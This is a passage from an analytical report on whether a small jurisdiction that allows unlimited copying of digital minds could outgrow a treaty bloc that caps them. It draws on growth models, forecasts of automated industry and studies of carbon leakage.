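How far the price falls depends on how much more work buyers want as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same total however low the price goes.

If a haven sells something nobody else supplies, the product's price falls as the haven grows. With a demand elasticity of 1, the price falls to 22% of its starting level once the haven has grown 4.5-fold, and growth stops there. To grow 99-fold, as it must to match a frozen covered population under the most permissive cap, the haven would need an elasticity of about 3. A haven that depended on one speciality would probably saturate its market early.

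A haven selling ordinary mental work can grow much further, because it starts as a tiny seller in a large market. Suppose its copies do 1% of the world's machine work and capped minds do the other 99%, with the same elasticity of 1. When the haven has grown 99-fold, it matches the capped minds' output, but total supply has only about doubled. The price has therefore fallen by about half, and the haven is still growing. It stops growing at 351 times its original size. The falling price delays the crossover from 6.6 years to 8.6. The market would stop the haven before it reached a majority only if the elasticity were below about 0.45, meaning that even very large price cuts would attract few new purchases.

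There is little sign of such saturation now. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group tracking AI trends, reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% that year, even though the world's stock of AI compute had roughly tripled the year before. These figures concern today's AI systems, and a boom in demand can end. Hanson adds that labour markets take time to absorb newcomers, because people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues. A haven could therefore make copies faster than it can place them, even if it would have enough customers in the long run.

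All of this assumes that the treaty's members buy the haven's work. If they refuse, the haven must find other customers or do without any.

### When the haven can live off its own economy

Minds in the haven could also work for each other. Some would design chips, others would run power stations or direct the robots that build data centres, and all of them would need more machines. If the haven made everything that goes into a new unit of compute, outside demand would no longer limit its growth. Wages could then halve without slowing growth, because hardware prices would also halve and the build rate depends only on the ratio of wages to hardware prices.

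Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated industrial sector, producing mainly machinery, materials, energy and factories, would need neither human labour nor inputs from the rest of the economy. But his calculation assumes an economy with the industries of the United States, and a small haven would start without most of them. Forethought notes that even large countries don't make every essential product, and gives the example of semiconductors, which are made in many steps across different countries. A country that did every step alone would be far less productive at first.

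A haven would therefore be only partly self-sufficient for a long time. At Binder's prices, the server is about 65% of the cost of a unit, and the building, power and cooling are the rest. A haven that could build the rest itself would still have to buy the servers from abroad, if anyone would sell them. At a build rate of 0.9, this would take the earnings of about 3% of its minds while wages were near $30 an hour, but 58% at $1.62 an hour. So the haven has a strong reason to learn to make its own chips before the price of its exports falls.

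The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a simple model of an automated sector that begins with no capital of its own. Outsiders invest a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output in it, and it reinvests everything it produces, growing at rate g. If k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, the sector becomes as large as the existing economy after

t = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

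years. Investing 13% of output, close to the most that the American economy could plausibly divert, gives about five years. Investing 0.1% gives about twelve. That smaller sum is roughly $30 billion a year at the size of the American economy, which a prosperous small state might well raise from exports or foreign investors. The model is generous to a haven, since it assumes that the sector can buy whatever it lacks.

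### How quickly hardware could double

The computing power of the world's AI chips is already doubling in less than a year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of all AI chips has grown somewhat faster than 2.5-fold a year. It tripled in 2025, a doubling time of under eight months, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

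The number of running copies can rise faster than this. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute therefore grew nearly 1.8-fold.

Today's growth relies on investors moving money into AI from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and thinks fourfold annual growth could continue only if AI began to accelerate the whole economy. A small buyer has more room to grow. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold while the world's tripled. If a haven started with 1% of world compute and outgrew world compute by the same ratio each year, it would hold half of the total after nearly fourteen years, though by then it could grow little faster than the chip industry.

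#### Estimates for an automated economy

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly machines could build more machines once AI can direct robots as well as people direct their bodies. Both assume today's physical technology. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, while slow construction would lengthen it. They settle on about a year or less.

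Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, as well as a very productive person, might do $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the manufacturer can use existing factories. Building new ones that quickly would be far more expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human planning. They trust this method less than the first. Their appendix concludes with a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

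Davidson later accepted that doubling could take less than a year once AI had rapidly improved its own software. Learning by doing could also speed up growth. He and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of robot numbers, a haven that started at one doubling a year would complete the 6.6 doublings it needs in about 4.7 years.

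Binder's method is more detailed. He uses government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and looks for the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together. If x is the list of industry outputs, balanced growth at rate g requires

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is the output that production uses up, Dx is the output that replaces worn-out capital, and B gives the stock of each capital good that an industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The largest g with a workable solution is called the von Neumann growth rate. With only one industry, this rate is the build rate minus the wear-out rate. The table shows Binder's growth rates converted to doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

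| Assumption added | Months to double, factories staffed day and night with normal downtime | Months to double, factories running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and compute replace labour at a cost | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, structures six | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 26 | 15 |

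These rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery is 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today. The second part of the series models the transition between the two. In that model, electricity and other utilities are the slowest essential sectors to expand, and they take between two and a half and seven years to double the first time, depending on construction delays and saving. The second doubling takes roughly half as long. A haven might start even further from the right mix, but while it was small it could import machine tools and generators, which the world economy as a whole can't do.

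Hanson forecasts much faster growth. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he observes that the economy's doubling time fell by a factor of more than 150 when farming began and again when industry began. Another change of that size would reduce it from the present fifteen years to about five weeks. He suspects this change will happen within a century or so and take only about five years. But he doesn't identify the machines that would make such growth possible, and two past transitions are weak evidence for a third. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling in days or weeks may eventually be physically possible, since fruit flies can do it in days and rats in about six weeks. That would require technology far beyond that of present factories, so a doubling time between one and three years seems a more reasonable assumption for a haven's first decade of automated growth.

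### Physical bottlenecks

Even that range could be optimistic. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the main obstacle may be doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology, but doubted that this would prevent fairly fast growth. The obstacle would affect a haven more than most places, because a haven's population depends on how many minds its chips can run, and idle capacity in other industries, such as steel, would not increase that number.

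Energy also limits how fast a haven can grow. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, 1% of the world's AI chips needs about 0.2 gigawatts, and a 99-fold expansion needs about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 22 large reactors. More efficient chips would need less, but a small state would still have to multiply its electricity supply. Binder estimates that giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time of an automated economy from about 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and batteries. Oil could not sustain growth indefinitely, because a fourfold expansion of the world's capital would largely exhaust oil reserves.

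Construction delays become more expensive as growth speeds up, because money tied up in an unfinished building could have doubled elsewhere. If new structures took two years to become useful, Binder's doubling time would rise from 11 months to 17, though growth would still be far faster than any in history. Growth would slow more if all kinds of mining, including oil and gas, needed twenty times as much capital. The economy would then take just over four years to double.

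Some work may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. Twentyfold growth is reassuring for a large economy, but a haven needs to grow 99-fold and may have few inhabitants. After growing twentyfold, it would have completed only 4.3 of the 6.6 doublings it needs, and would then have to attract human workers from abroad or automate the remaining tasks.

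Economists disagree about whether any of this is likely. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by Asterisk, one participant gave a 65% chance that automating most human tasks would make growth at least ten times faster than the past century's for a decade or more. His opponent put the chance at 10% to 20%. Open Philanthropy defines such "explosive growth" as 30% a year, which would double the economy every two to three years. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about his estimates. Someone who reposted it objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

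Binder accepts that growth would be slow if full automation never arrived. A haven might still have digital minds, but it could not build its own industry without a large human workforce. It would have to grow by selling mental work and buying machines, and could expand no faster than foreign factories were able and willing to supply them.

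## Whether the capped majority could outgrow the haven

A cap on copying digital minds does not restrict mindless software, and the treaty's members own 99% of the machines that could run it. Whether the haven grows faster therefore depends on how much of an economy's work needs minds. If mindless software can do nearly all of it, the members' compute can grow about as fast as the haven's. A treaty that reserves a fixed fraction of that compute for minds would then keep its majority for as long as the two sides grew at the same rate.

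### Whether software without minds can do the work

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, treats intelligence as a matter of doing and consciousness as a matter of being, so in principle a system could have either without the other. The two may broadly go together across living things, but the evidence for this is somewhat circular, because people judge which animals are conscious partly by how clever they seem.

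Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) give an evolutionary argument for separating intelligence from awareness in their paper *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*. A mammal plans by imagining possible futures, using the same brain circuits that process real sights and sounds. Those circuits also trigger automatic reactions such as fight or flight. An animal that couldn't tell an imagined predator from a real one would keep running away from its own thoughts, so it needs a sense of what is happening here and now. Engineers can build a planning machine without such reflexes, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that it could reach any level of intelligence without this awareness. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a robot that plans must also keep its sensor readings apart from its simulations, and it isn't obvious why that wouldn't count as the same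 distinction.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes designing networks to avoid consciousness. One method is to make a network more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output in a single step and so has almost no internal processing to which a theory of consciousness could apply. Others are to break up whatever unity an experience would need, or to make the design fail the conditions for consciousness in popular theories. Hoel thinks many companies that would never admit their models might be conscious would still adopt such designs as a precaution. Companies under a cap would have a stronger reason, since a machine that was clearly not a mind would need no permit. It is unclear how much ability would be lost. A lookup table that behaved intelligently would have to be astronomically large, so moving far towards one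 could be expensive.

Regulators would also have to decide which existing systems are minds. An emulated human brain plainly is one, but Hoel reports that the latest attempt to combine many theories into one probability for AI gives a range from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. A cautious regulator might count most of the covered area's AI systems as minds, and the cap would then restrict the software that was supposed to replace digital minds.

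If mindless software did the same work as digital minds at the same price, employers in the haven would also have no particular reason to pay for minds. The haven's population would then grow only through people who wanted copies for their own sake.

### What a cap would cost the covered economy

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, provides a way to estimate the cost. He models an economy as a long list of necessary tasks, where doing a great deal of one cannot make up for skipping another. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, output is

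Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is machine capital, L the number of workers and A their productivity. While some tasks still need people, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. Once machines can do everything, the economy grows steadily at the build rate less the wear-out rate, just as a haven does. His benchmark for this growth is 18% a year, which he takes from an earlier economic model. An investment share of 25%, a yearly output of 0.92 per unit of capital and 5% wear would produce it.

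His subject is poor countries, and the extension to a cap is original arithmetic. Let m be the share of tasks that only minds can do, and treat compute as the only capital, equally productive with or without minds. An economy without a cap would give minds a fraction m of its compute. If the treaty holds them to a smaller fraction u, output falls to

(u/m)^m × ((1 − u)/(1 − m))^(1 − m)

of what it would otherwise be. The table applies this to a covered area that faces a haven with 1% of world compute, growing at 18%. The haven also uses minds only for the tasks that need them.

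| Tasks that need minds (m) | Compute open to minds (u) | Covered output, compared with no cap | Covered growth per year | Years until the haven has most of the minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 100% | 18% | never |
| 5% | 1% | 96% | 17% | 321 |
| 25% | 10% | 91% | 16% | 181 |
| 25% | 1% | 55% | 8% | 13 |
| 50% | 10% | 60% | 9% | 32 |
| 50% | 1% | 20% | slightly below zero | 4 |

A loose cap does surprisingly little economic harm, even if a quarter of all tasks need minds, but a strict one is ruinous unless mindless software can do nearly everything. Faster growth shortens all the waits. With the build rate of 0.9 and wear-out rate of 0.2 from the earlier examples, the 181-year wait falls to 46 years and the 32-year wait falls to 8. The members' own citizens could also do some of the tasks that need minds, which would soften the early effects but matter less as the machine economy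 grew.

These figures assume that the permitted number of minds rises with compute. A treaty that instead froze the number would lose its majority in about 25 years at 18% growth, whatever happened to the rest of its economy. Even then, the members might still be able to outspend the haven many times over. Suppose the treaty froze the population at the size an uncapped economy would have had at the start, and a quarter of tasks require minds. By the time the haven had as many minds as the members, the members' compute would have grown about 24-fold, to about 24 times the haven's. If only a twentieth of tasks require minds, they would own about 67 times as much compute as the haven.

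Mindless software might also arrive later than digital minds. Latham-Proença shows that if two economies get the same boost to growth, B, but one gets it D years later, the ratio of their incomes grows by a factor of e^(BD) and then stops growing. If the boost is 16 percentage points, a ten-year wait for good mindless software would multiply the ratio by nearly five, lifting the haven from 1% of the world economy to about 5%. The haven would need a wait of 29 years to catch up with the covered economy, or only 6.6 years if the haven's economy doubled annually while the covered economy did not grow.

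### When larger economies grow faster

The calculations so far give two economies the same growth rate if they use the same technology, whatever their size. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. After the arrival of artificial general intelligence, countries could invest output in making more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. His illustrative equation is

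Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k sets the strength of the feedback. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The equation gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY0). A real economy would run into physical limits first, but the date is a useful marker for runaway growth.

If the haven starts with an output of 1 and the covered area with 99, and both grow freely and separately, the covered area reaches runaway growth after 1/(99k) years and the haven after 1/k years, 99 times as long. If the covered area starts growing at a rate of 0.69 a year (one doubling a year, if the rate stayed constant), it reaches runaway growth in 17 months and the haven does in 143 years. In those 17 months, the haven would grow by about 1%.

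Suppose that the cap freezes the covered economy completely. The haven's output matches it when 1/(1 − kt) reaches 99, which takes 0.99/k years. Steady growth at the same initial rate would take 4.6/k. For a haven that starts at a rate of 0.69 a year, that is 17 months instead of 6.6 years. The warning would come very late, because the haven would have only about 2% of combined output after nearly nine months and 9% after 16 months, then reach half about seven weeks later.

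Most real caps would fall between these extremes. If the cap left the covered economy growing at half the speed of an uncapped economy of the same size, it would still begin by growing about 50 times as fast as the haven. The haven would outgrow it only if the cap cut its growth rate by a factor of more than 99. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the growth rate is proportional to size. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot numbers double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, and the upper end of that range implies a weaker effect of size. If their estimate applied to each economy separately, the covered area would grow between 2.5 and 99 times as fast as the haven without a cap. At 2.5 times, a cap that cut the covered area's growth rate by 60% would cancel the advantage of size.

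### Trade, self-sufficiency and copied technology

Davidson then raises several objections to his own argument. He asks whether a leading country could leave everyone else behind, so the objections often have different implications for a small haven, and sometimes opposite ones.

The advantage of size belongs to whichever group of countries trades together. Davidson gives the example of the United States, which produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. A haven with 1% would fall far short, and it could not credibly threaten to stop trading, because its share would then shrink towards nothing. Davidson thinks the natural bargain for a country below half is one that keeps everyone's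 share constant, and notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

But that bargain would not protect a cap. If the members traded freely with the haven, the haven would share the growth of an economy a hundred times its own size. The members would have the same growth, minus whatever growth the cap prevented. Trade would remove the haven's main weakness, and the outcome would then depend on the slower process in the table above.

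No country makes everything it needs, so isolation would hurt even a leader. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The damage would be much less equal between a haven and a treaty bloc, because the haven would lose access to 99% of world production and the bloc to only 1%. The exception is a haven that controls an essential step in production, which could bargain for access to almost anything. The Netherlands, for example, has only about 1% of world output, but it is home to ASML, whose chipmaking machines are Davidson's example of something the United States would struggle to replace.

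The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy a leader's technology. Developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Such copying makes it hard for a leader to pull away, but it helps a haven, which could use the results of research by an economy 99 times its size. Copying would bring the haven up to the members' level of technology but no further. The members would gain little by copying the haven's main advantage, because they already know how to copy minds and have decided not to.

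Davidson also expects most manufacturing after general AI to happen outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. For example, American AI might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. If the haven's minds sold their designs abroad in the same way, much of the resulting industry would grow inside the area the cap covers. The haven's companies might eventually buy that industry, and Davidson leaves open the possibility that American firms would do the same in his scenario.

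To keep its technology from spreading, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson doubts that the United States would manage this without a large, coordinated effort, and it would be harder still for the many members of a treaty. He also raises the problem that if 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to begin. He suggests that a shared ideology might reassure them. A treaty on copying would at least give its members a common purpose, although some would presumably care about it much more than others.

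### A small country with a head start

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson is too cautious. He argued in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that gradual progress in AI could still leave one group far ahead of its rivals. Commenting on Forethought's essay, he wrote that even a small nation "could easily outgrow the rest of the world" if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in the period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and if the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. He added that an embargo might fail anyway, depending on how much industry and raw material a robot economy needs to get started.

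Kokotajlo's main reason is that technology leaks at a human pace. If AI makes the leader's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers will still need months to take a new product apart and learn from it, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since AI would be doing both. He was assuming similar AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo was assuming a leader with superhuman AI and rivals without it. Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead at that stage might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying could be too slow in that case, but he thought the rapid phase would end, after which others would have roughly equal AI and perhaps years to catch up.

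*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo's later reassessment, addresses the objection that nobody gained such an advantage in the industrial revolution. He answers that spies then had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. He also notes that a group that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them earns less and may lose to rivals that sell theirs.

Allowing copying does not by itself give a haven a head start in AI. The members could well have better systems, and they have 99 times as much compute for research. The haven would gain a lead only if the cap slowed the members' research, which could happen if research needs minds and the cap is very strict. With u at 0.1%, the haven could assign ten times as many minds to AI research as the whole covered area could. The members could reduce this risk by giving research priority for permits or by loosening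 the cap. Kokotajlo's other condition, that nobody attacks or blockades the country, restates the premise that there is no outside check, so his argument doesn't support that premise.

### A model of leads that grow or fade

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models the rivalry between a leader and a follower in more detail. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (x), how intensively they deploy AI (z) and their hardware capacity (h). Each gap Δ is a difference in logarithms, and a dash marks its yearly rate of change:

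Δx′ = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The first term in each line is a temporary head start. The λ terms determine whether a gap shrinks as rivals catch up or widens because of the lead itself. The leader learns from using AI (β), deploys more of it as it improves (ρ), and spends part of its extra income, Δy, on hardware (μ). The τ term acts as a brake when deployment outgrows hardware, and the min in the first line means a country learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

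A lead grows without limit if better technology directly speeds up further improvement by enough to outweigh imitation, which makes λx positive. Even if every gap would close when left alone, the lead can also grow if use leads to learning, and learning to more use, strongly enough to outweigh the forces that close the gaps. When hardware is scarce, this loop runs through income instead, as the leader earns more, buys more machines, runs more AI and learns from it.

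Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. Averaged over all settings, the gap closed in 21% of runs. In another 28%, the model was in a diverging state, but the leader ended only about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. This share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

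The 51% depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that technology leads fed on themselves in nearly two thirds of all runs. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only 82, about 5%, reached one. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those 82, and it is the mechanism most like a haven buying more machines for its minds.

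#### How far the model fits a haven

In Sytsma's model, the two sides start level and the leader then gets a head start, whereas the haven starts with a ninety-ninth of the covered area's compute. The model leaves out this difference because it measures gaps per head. But even if a haven with a thousandth of the world's people became a hundred times as rich per head as everyone else, it would produce only about 9% of world output. The model also omits the advantages of size. A country's learning depends on how intensively it uses AI, so a small haven learns as quickly as a continent that uses AI equally intensively.

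In another respect, the model may understate a haven's advantage. The head starts in Sytsma's model fade within a few years, while a cap would hold back the members' deployment for as long as it lasted. But making that advantage permanent does not necessarily produce runaway growth. Suppose the cap adds 0.1 a year to the haven's lead in deployment, leads in technology and deployment both fade at 20% a year, and β and ρ are 0.1. With ample hardware and fast investment, the haven's income per head settles at about 2.7 times the members'.

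Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely in both economies. He doesn't model trade between them, alliances against the leader or military action. He also notes that some of the unlimited leads would become finite, though very large, if followers caught up faster as the gap widened.

#### Acting early or late

Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower adopt one of two policies once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced compute with restrictions on supply chains and on building infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the percentage of these runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

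| Policy and strength | Technology lead feeds on itself | Technology lead fades by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. Denial works well against a lead that depends on buying hardware and poorly against one that comes from AI improving itself. Against a self-improvement lead, acting before the gap reached fivefold raised the success rate of strong denial to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. His results support this less clearly for hardware leads, where strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points.

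Treaty members who waited for Sytsma's trigger, a fivefold gap, might find that the gap already existed. A haven with 1% of the world's compute and 0.1% of its people has ten times as much compute per head as the members do. If compute produced most of the haven's income, the haven would be past the trigger on the first day, while its economy was still about a hundredth of the world's.

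## How a cap drives compute and minds towards the haven

So far the haven has grown only from the 1% of the world's compute it started with. But a cap also gives owners of machines in the covered area a reason to move them there, so the haven could become several times larger before its minds have built anything.

### Why a machine earns more outside the cap

Without a cap, a machine would earn about the same whether it ran a mind or mindless software, because owners would switch to whichever use paid better. A cap stops owners from switching more machines to running minds, so work that needs a mind becomes scarce and its price rises. Owners use the machines barred from running minds for the remaining work, which pushes its price down.

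The task model adapted from Latham-Proença gives the size of the effect, again by this report's own arithmetic. Let m be the share of tasks that need minds, as before, and Y the covered area's output as a fraction of what it would be with no cap. A machine running a mind earns mY/u times as much as a machine in an uncapped economy, and one running mindless software earns (1 − m)Y/(1 − u) times as much. With m at 25% and u at 10%, Y is 0.91, so the multiple is 2.3 for a machine running a mind and 0.76 for one running mindless software.

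Inside the covered area, only an owner with a permit can collect the higher income, and if permits are for sale, their price will rise to match the extra income. The haven requires no permit, so an owner who ships a machine there can triple its earnings, less the cost of moving it.

The table keeps m at 25%. Its last two columns assume that machines and services cross borders freely and that total world compute is fixed. Owners then move machines to the haven until minds occupy a quarter of world compute, the same share as without the treaty. The haven ends up with (m − u)/(1 − u) of world compute.

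| Compute open to minds (u) | Earnings of a machine running a mind (no cap = 1) | Earnings of a machine running mindless software | Haven's share of world compute when moving stops paying | Haven's share of all running copies at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.93 | 6% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.76 | 17% | 67% |
| 1% | 13.8 | 0.42 | 24% | 97% |

So a haven could get a majority of all running copies without building any machines. This is an extreme case, since moving machines costs money and a small state may not have enough electricity to run them. A sixth of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need nearly four gigawatts.

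Investment would probably move first, because a company that has not yet built a data centre loses little by choosing another site. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, a haven with 1% of it could reach 5% within the year by attracting 7% of the new chips, even if no existing machine moved. Owners could also ship existing machines, but they would have to pay for freight and new buildings and would lose some months of income. Export controls would stop some of these shipments, while others would continue illegally.

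Owners can send minds to the haven as files, without shipping anything. The original can keep its permit and go on working in the covered area while its copies work in the haven. If the original does leave, its permit becomes available to another mind. Either way, the haven's population grows while the covered population stays at the cap.

The copies can then sell their work over the network to customers in the covered area. Jobs that need a body on site are harder to do from abroad, but a contract lawyer can work from anywhere. The treaty's members would have trouble stopping this trade, partly because their own citizens would get scarce services more cheaply.

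Higher earnings also speed up the haven's growth. If every machine earned 2.3 times as much and hardware prices did not change, a haven with the build rate of 0.9 from the earlier examples would double in four and a half months instead of a year. This faster growth would last until the haven's own sales brought the price of minds' work back down.

### The leakage rate

Climate economists measure this kind of displacement with a leakage rate, which is the increase in emissions outside a regulated area divided by the reduction inside it. For a cap on copying, the leakage rate is the number of extra copies the cap causes to run in the haven, divided by the number it removes from the covered area.

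Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. The haven has one unit, already full of minds, and the covered area has 99. Without a cap, minds would occupy 58 of the 99. The treaty sets u at 40%, and owners respond by shipping four units to the haven. Minds may now occupy 38 of the 95 units left in the covered area. The cap has removed 20 units' worth of minds from the covered area and added four units' worth to the haven, so the leakage rate is 4/20, or 20%.

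Four fifths of the reduction is real, but the haven is now five times as large. Before the move, it needed 5.3 doublings to match a frozen covered population, and it now needs 2.9. The difference of about 2.4 doublings would be the same at any fixed value of u, because it depends only on the haven's share of compute rising from 1% to 5%. At one doubling a year, the haven would match the covered population nearly two and a half years sooner.

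The leakage rate compares the haven's extra copies with the reduction in copies across a very large capped area, but the haven's prospects depend on how many copies it gains relative to its small starting size. In this example, a leakage rate of only 5% would double the haven's size.

### Places that can change their laws quickly

Hanson's essay *Flexible Law Wins* suggests which places might attract such an influx. Hanson considers four advantages that could make a place the first where a much faster kind of economic growth becomes large. Inventing the technology helps, but less than technologists assume. Having the necessary inputs and strong demand for the outputs matters more, and both favour the most prosperous and well-balanced economies. Hanson thinks the fourth advantage, flexible law, "may matter most". Growth fast enough to remake an economy within five years will soon conflict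 with many existing laws, so it won't become large in places that need years of consultation to make even small changes.

A treaty with many members is very hard to change, since each change needs the consent of governments with different interests. Changing the law in a small state might require persuading only a few ministers. But Hanson's points about inputs and demand favour the covered area, which has 99% of the compute and most of the customers. He considers it quite unclear which places will benefit most. His essay is a short argument without data, and it does not discuss caps on copying.

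Hanson adds that a place must be able to commit to its new laws. An announcement will not attract investors if the government could easily reverse it or fail to enforce it. Anyone who sends machines to a haven must therefore consider whether it will give in to pressure from members to sign the treaty. A haven that wavers might attract little hardware even if its law allows unlimited copying.

### What carbon pricing has moved

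Researchers have studied leakage from carbon pricing far more than leakage from any other policy. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits to emit. In 2025, 38 such schemes covered about 23% of the world's emissions.

Twenty-five of the studies used economic models to predict leakage rates, which ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means emissions outside the scheme also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads. Chen and colleagues then ran a regression on 217 estimates from these studies to see why they differed. The predicted rate fell by nearly five percentage points for each additional ten points of world emissions covered. Border tariffs and similar protective measures lowered it by about nine points. In one of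 the models they reviewed, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

Evidence of what companies actually did is more mixed. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of international trade and found an effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no significant overall effect on transfers of emissions within companies. For investment, the pooled effect was 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59), so emissions trading does seem to send some investment elsewhere. These effect sizes are not leakage rates, and each comes from only a few studies. Chen and colleagues note that many models leave out the movement of investment because they are built on the assumption that capital cannot move.

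Multinational companies should find it easiest to shift production, since they already have sites in several countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) therefore examined the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014. Chen and colleagues report that it found no significant shift out of the European scheme. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) did find one. When multinationals faced higher carbon prices in Europe, emissions rose at their African subsidiaries. The companies invested less at home while their worldwide investment stayed the same, as one would expect if they were relocating.

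Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes a study of German companies that used confidential central bank data. For the vast majority of companies in the emissions trading scheme, the study found no rise in foreign investment caused by the scheme. Chen and colleagues add that in France and Germany the effect was stronger in "footloose" industries, whose plant is easier to move. An industry of digital minds, which consists of computers and files, would be more footloose than any of these.

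*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper, estimates actual leakage rates from data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median rate is about 3%, but the average is 14% because a minority of cases leak heavily, especially in small open economies and in basic metals. The next table applies these rates, and some from models, to the haven in the worked example, again assuming that the cap removes 20 units' worth of minds from the covered area.

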